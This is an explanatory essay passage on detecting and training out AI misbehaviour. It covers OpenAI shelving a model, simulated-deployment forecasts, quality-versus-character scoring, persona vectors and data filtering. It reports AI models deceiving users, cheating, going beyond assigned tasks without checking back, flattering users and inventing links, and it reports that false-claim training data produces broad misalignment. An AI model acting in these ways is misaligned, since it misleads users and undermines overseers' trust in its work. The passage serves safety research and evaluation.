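OpenAI has since withheld a model because of how it behaved. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was supposed to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

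This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI said it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. But testers can describe and count cases of deception and exceeding instructions, so the cancellation doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers again had only a feeling that something was off.

Much of OpenAI's published process now consists of measuring specific behaviors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model deceives users about its coding work, whether it is honest when its search tool is broken, and whether it respects restrictions. It also includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulated use.

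*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI makes such forecasts. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and AI graders count the known kinds. In tests on several GPT-5 models, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of some misbehavior changed by at least half after release. Its estimate of the rate could still be badly wrong. For one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

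A developer could use the same method to investigate a tester's vague doubt. If the tester can point to a reply that praised a bad plan, the developer can define "praises a plan with a serious flaw" as a category and count how often the old and new models' replies fall into it in the same simulated conversations. The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a problem that builds up as the user and the new model respond to each other.

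### A weighted sum or a minimum

A developer that does have a number for character needs a rule for combining it with quality. Suppose response P scores 9 out of 10 for quality and 2 for character, while Q scores 7 for both. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for character, P wins:

P: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Q: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.0

If the developer instead requires a character score of at least 4 and then picks the best remaining response for quality, Q wins.

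A weighted sum uses all the information in both scores, and a small rating error changes the total only slightly. It also makes the trade-off explicit. Under these weights, one point of quality is worth four points of character. But the weights are hard to choose. Q would win if character counted for more than about 29%, and few developers could explain why 20% is right and 30% is wrong.

A minimum makes sense for traits that high quality should never excuse. If P's low score reflects an attempt to deceive the user, better writing doesn't make the deception acceptable and may make it more effective. Under the persona selection model, training on P might also make the AI more deceptive elsewhere. A minimum also can't be outweighed by new signals, as OpenAI's main reward signal apparently was.

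With a minimum character score, a small rating error can change whether a response passes. Suppose individual character ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer averages three of them. A response that deserves 4.5 will fall below the minimum of 4 about 28% of the time, and one that deserves 3 will pass about 12% of the time. With twelve ratings, those figures drop to about 12% and 1%. Extra ratings are worth paying for only when the first few put a response close to the minimum.

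In the coffee-cart example, a badly chosen minimum would pick the worst response. A rater gave the curt catch 5 out of 5 for quality and 2 for character, and gave the warm miss 1 and 4. If the developer requires at least 3 for character, only the warm miss passes, with its $9,000 error. The weighted sum correctly ranks the curt catch higher, 4.4 to 1.6. The minimum fails here because the character score includes friendliness, so it rejects a brusque response as if it were dishonest. The developer should set one minimum for honesty alone and another for accuracy. If no response passes both, the developer should get a new response rather than train on the least bad one.

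During training, a developer can also use a penalty that grows as the character score falls further below the minimum:

reward = quality − penalty rate × (points below the minimum)

P is two points below the minimum, so with a penalty rate of 2 its reward is 9 − 2 × 2 = 5, which is lower than Q's 7. A response that scores 3.9 for character loses only 0.2 points, so a small rating error no longer has a large effect on the reward.

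### When a minimum rewards seeming good

A character score based on human impressions measures how honest a response seems. In the experiments on personal disputes, people rated the flattering AI as more honest, so a minimum score based on their ratings would have favored it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested what happens when an AI judge rewards attractive traits. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with models trained on rubrics that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement with users by 2.95 percentage points. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that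 rewarding apparent kindness can produce flattery, but not that it usually does.

The interpretability company Goodfire found a similar problem with apparent helpfulness. After training on preference comparisons, a model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. The links looked authoritative, but nearly all were made up.

A weighted sum carries the same risk, and is worse in one respect because it rewards every extra point of apparent honesty, while a minimum gives the AI nothing more to gain once it passes. The risk also grows the more often the developer applies the rule. The AI has little opportunity to exploit the raters if the developer uses a minimum once to choose among existing responses, but many chances to learn what misleads them if the developer uses it as a reward through thousands of rounds of training. A developer that trains this way needs another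 measure of character that doesn't depend on how responses strike people.

### How persona vectors work

Persona vectors offer one such measure, because they come from the model's internal activity. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as a way to detect and change traits such as sycophancy. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those activations associated with a trait.

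*Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the research published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the steps. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the name and description of a trait. It wrote pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other its opposite, along with 40 neutral questions. The model under study answered each question ten times under each instruction. The researchers then averaged one layer's activations over the answers that showed the trait, did the same for the answers that didn't, and subtracted:

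persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the language they are in.

To score a training example, the researchers had the model write its own answer to the same prompt and compared the activations for the two answers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula, in which the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results:

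score = persona vector · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8) and the training answer's activations differ from those of the model's own answer by (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A positive score means the training answer is further in the sycophantic direction than the model's own answer. If the model routinely flatters users, another flattering example scores near zero because it is about as sycophantic as what the model would have written, so training on it would add little sycophancy.

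Chen and colleagues scored eight datasets this way before training models on them. The higher a dataset's score for a trait, the more of that trait the model showed afterwards.

### What persona vectors catch and miss

This kind of check is useful only if it finds problems that people and ordinary filters miss. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor leading AI models could reliably spot the signals in training data that lead to unintended behavior.

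The clearest test comes from *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on false but harmless-looking claims about recent events. Some of the models became broadly misaligned. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and an AI judge looking for harm flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the examples in openly harmful datasets. But persona vectors scored the false datasets higher than matching true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

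However, the vectors didn't identify which datasets were more dangerous. The researchers had made two datasets for each false claim. For one, they told the model writing the examples to assert the claim and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the claim was true. The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 claims, but the two kinds of dataset had similar persona scores. The vectors seem to have detected the falsehood but not how much harm it would do. They also cover only traits that someone has thought to look for.

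Kowal and colleagues tested whether the scores identify the training examples that cause a bad trait. They mixed harmless examples with equal numbers of bad ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model substantially reduced the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with Chen and colleagues' formula and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example changes the model. But Kowal and colleagues warn that shortcuts like Chen and colleagues' formula work less well when the training examples are very different from the situations where the behavior appears. This is a serious limitation for a developer worried that training on bad code will make a chatbot malicious in ordinary conversation.

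The check should use the model the developer plans to train. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most harmful training examples differed between models. It also found that removing examples by their estimated influence on the model worked better than removing them by rubric, even though the rubric's scores for wrongness and assertiveness were somewhat related to influence.

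An AI that reads the data can also catch problems that other filters miss. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI forecast which kinds of misbehavior a dataset would teach. A classifier given these forecasts found problematic examples that both OpenAI's fine-tuning filter and the same sort of classifier without forecasts had missed. Removing the flagged examples from real chat data usually made models choose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

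### Discarding, rewriting or rating again

Before changing the training data, the developer should find out why the scores disagree.

| What the developer finds | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character raters disagreed widely, or hadn't seen the full prompt or the correct answer | Rate again with the missing information | The problem may be in the rating |
| The content is right but the wording is harsh, as in the curt catch | Rewrite the wording, check the facts and rate both scores again | The correct content is worth keeping |
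| The response is likable but wrong, as in the warm miss | Use it only as the losing response in a comparison with a correct one | The model can learn that charm doesn't make up for an error |
| The response works only by deceiving someone, such as a sales letter that invents a deadline | Discard it | Without the deception, little of value is left |
| Raters see nothing wrong, but a persona vector gives it a high score for dishonesty | Have an expert check it, and discard it if the doubt remains and similar examples are plentiful | Losing one example usually costs little |

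Sometimes the prompt needs changing instead. Inoculation prompting, described earlier, can let a developer keep useful examples of insecure code. Chen and colleagues left the data unchanged and added the persona vector to the model's activations during training. The vector already moves the activations towards the trait, so training pushes the model less in that direction. The model picked up less of the trait and did no worse on a standard test of knowledge.

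For preference comparisons, correcting a bad rating can work better than deleting it. Goodfire studied a model that had started complying with harmful requests after training on such comparisons. Removing the comparisons flagged by its detector reduced this behavior by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in them reduced it by 78%. Many of the original ratings were probably wrong. A developer shouldn't reverse flagged ratings automatically, though, because if the detector is wrong, the model will learn the opposite of what careful raters intended.

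When the developer filters examples out of the training data, it should also train a copy of the model with the same number of examples removed at random, because training on less data can itself change a model's behavior. *Alignment Forecasting* made this kind of comparison and found mixed results for the filtered data. If the two copies behave equally well, the filter isn't worth using.
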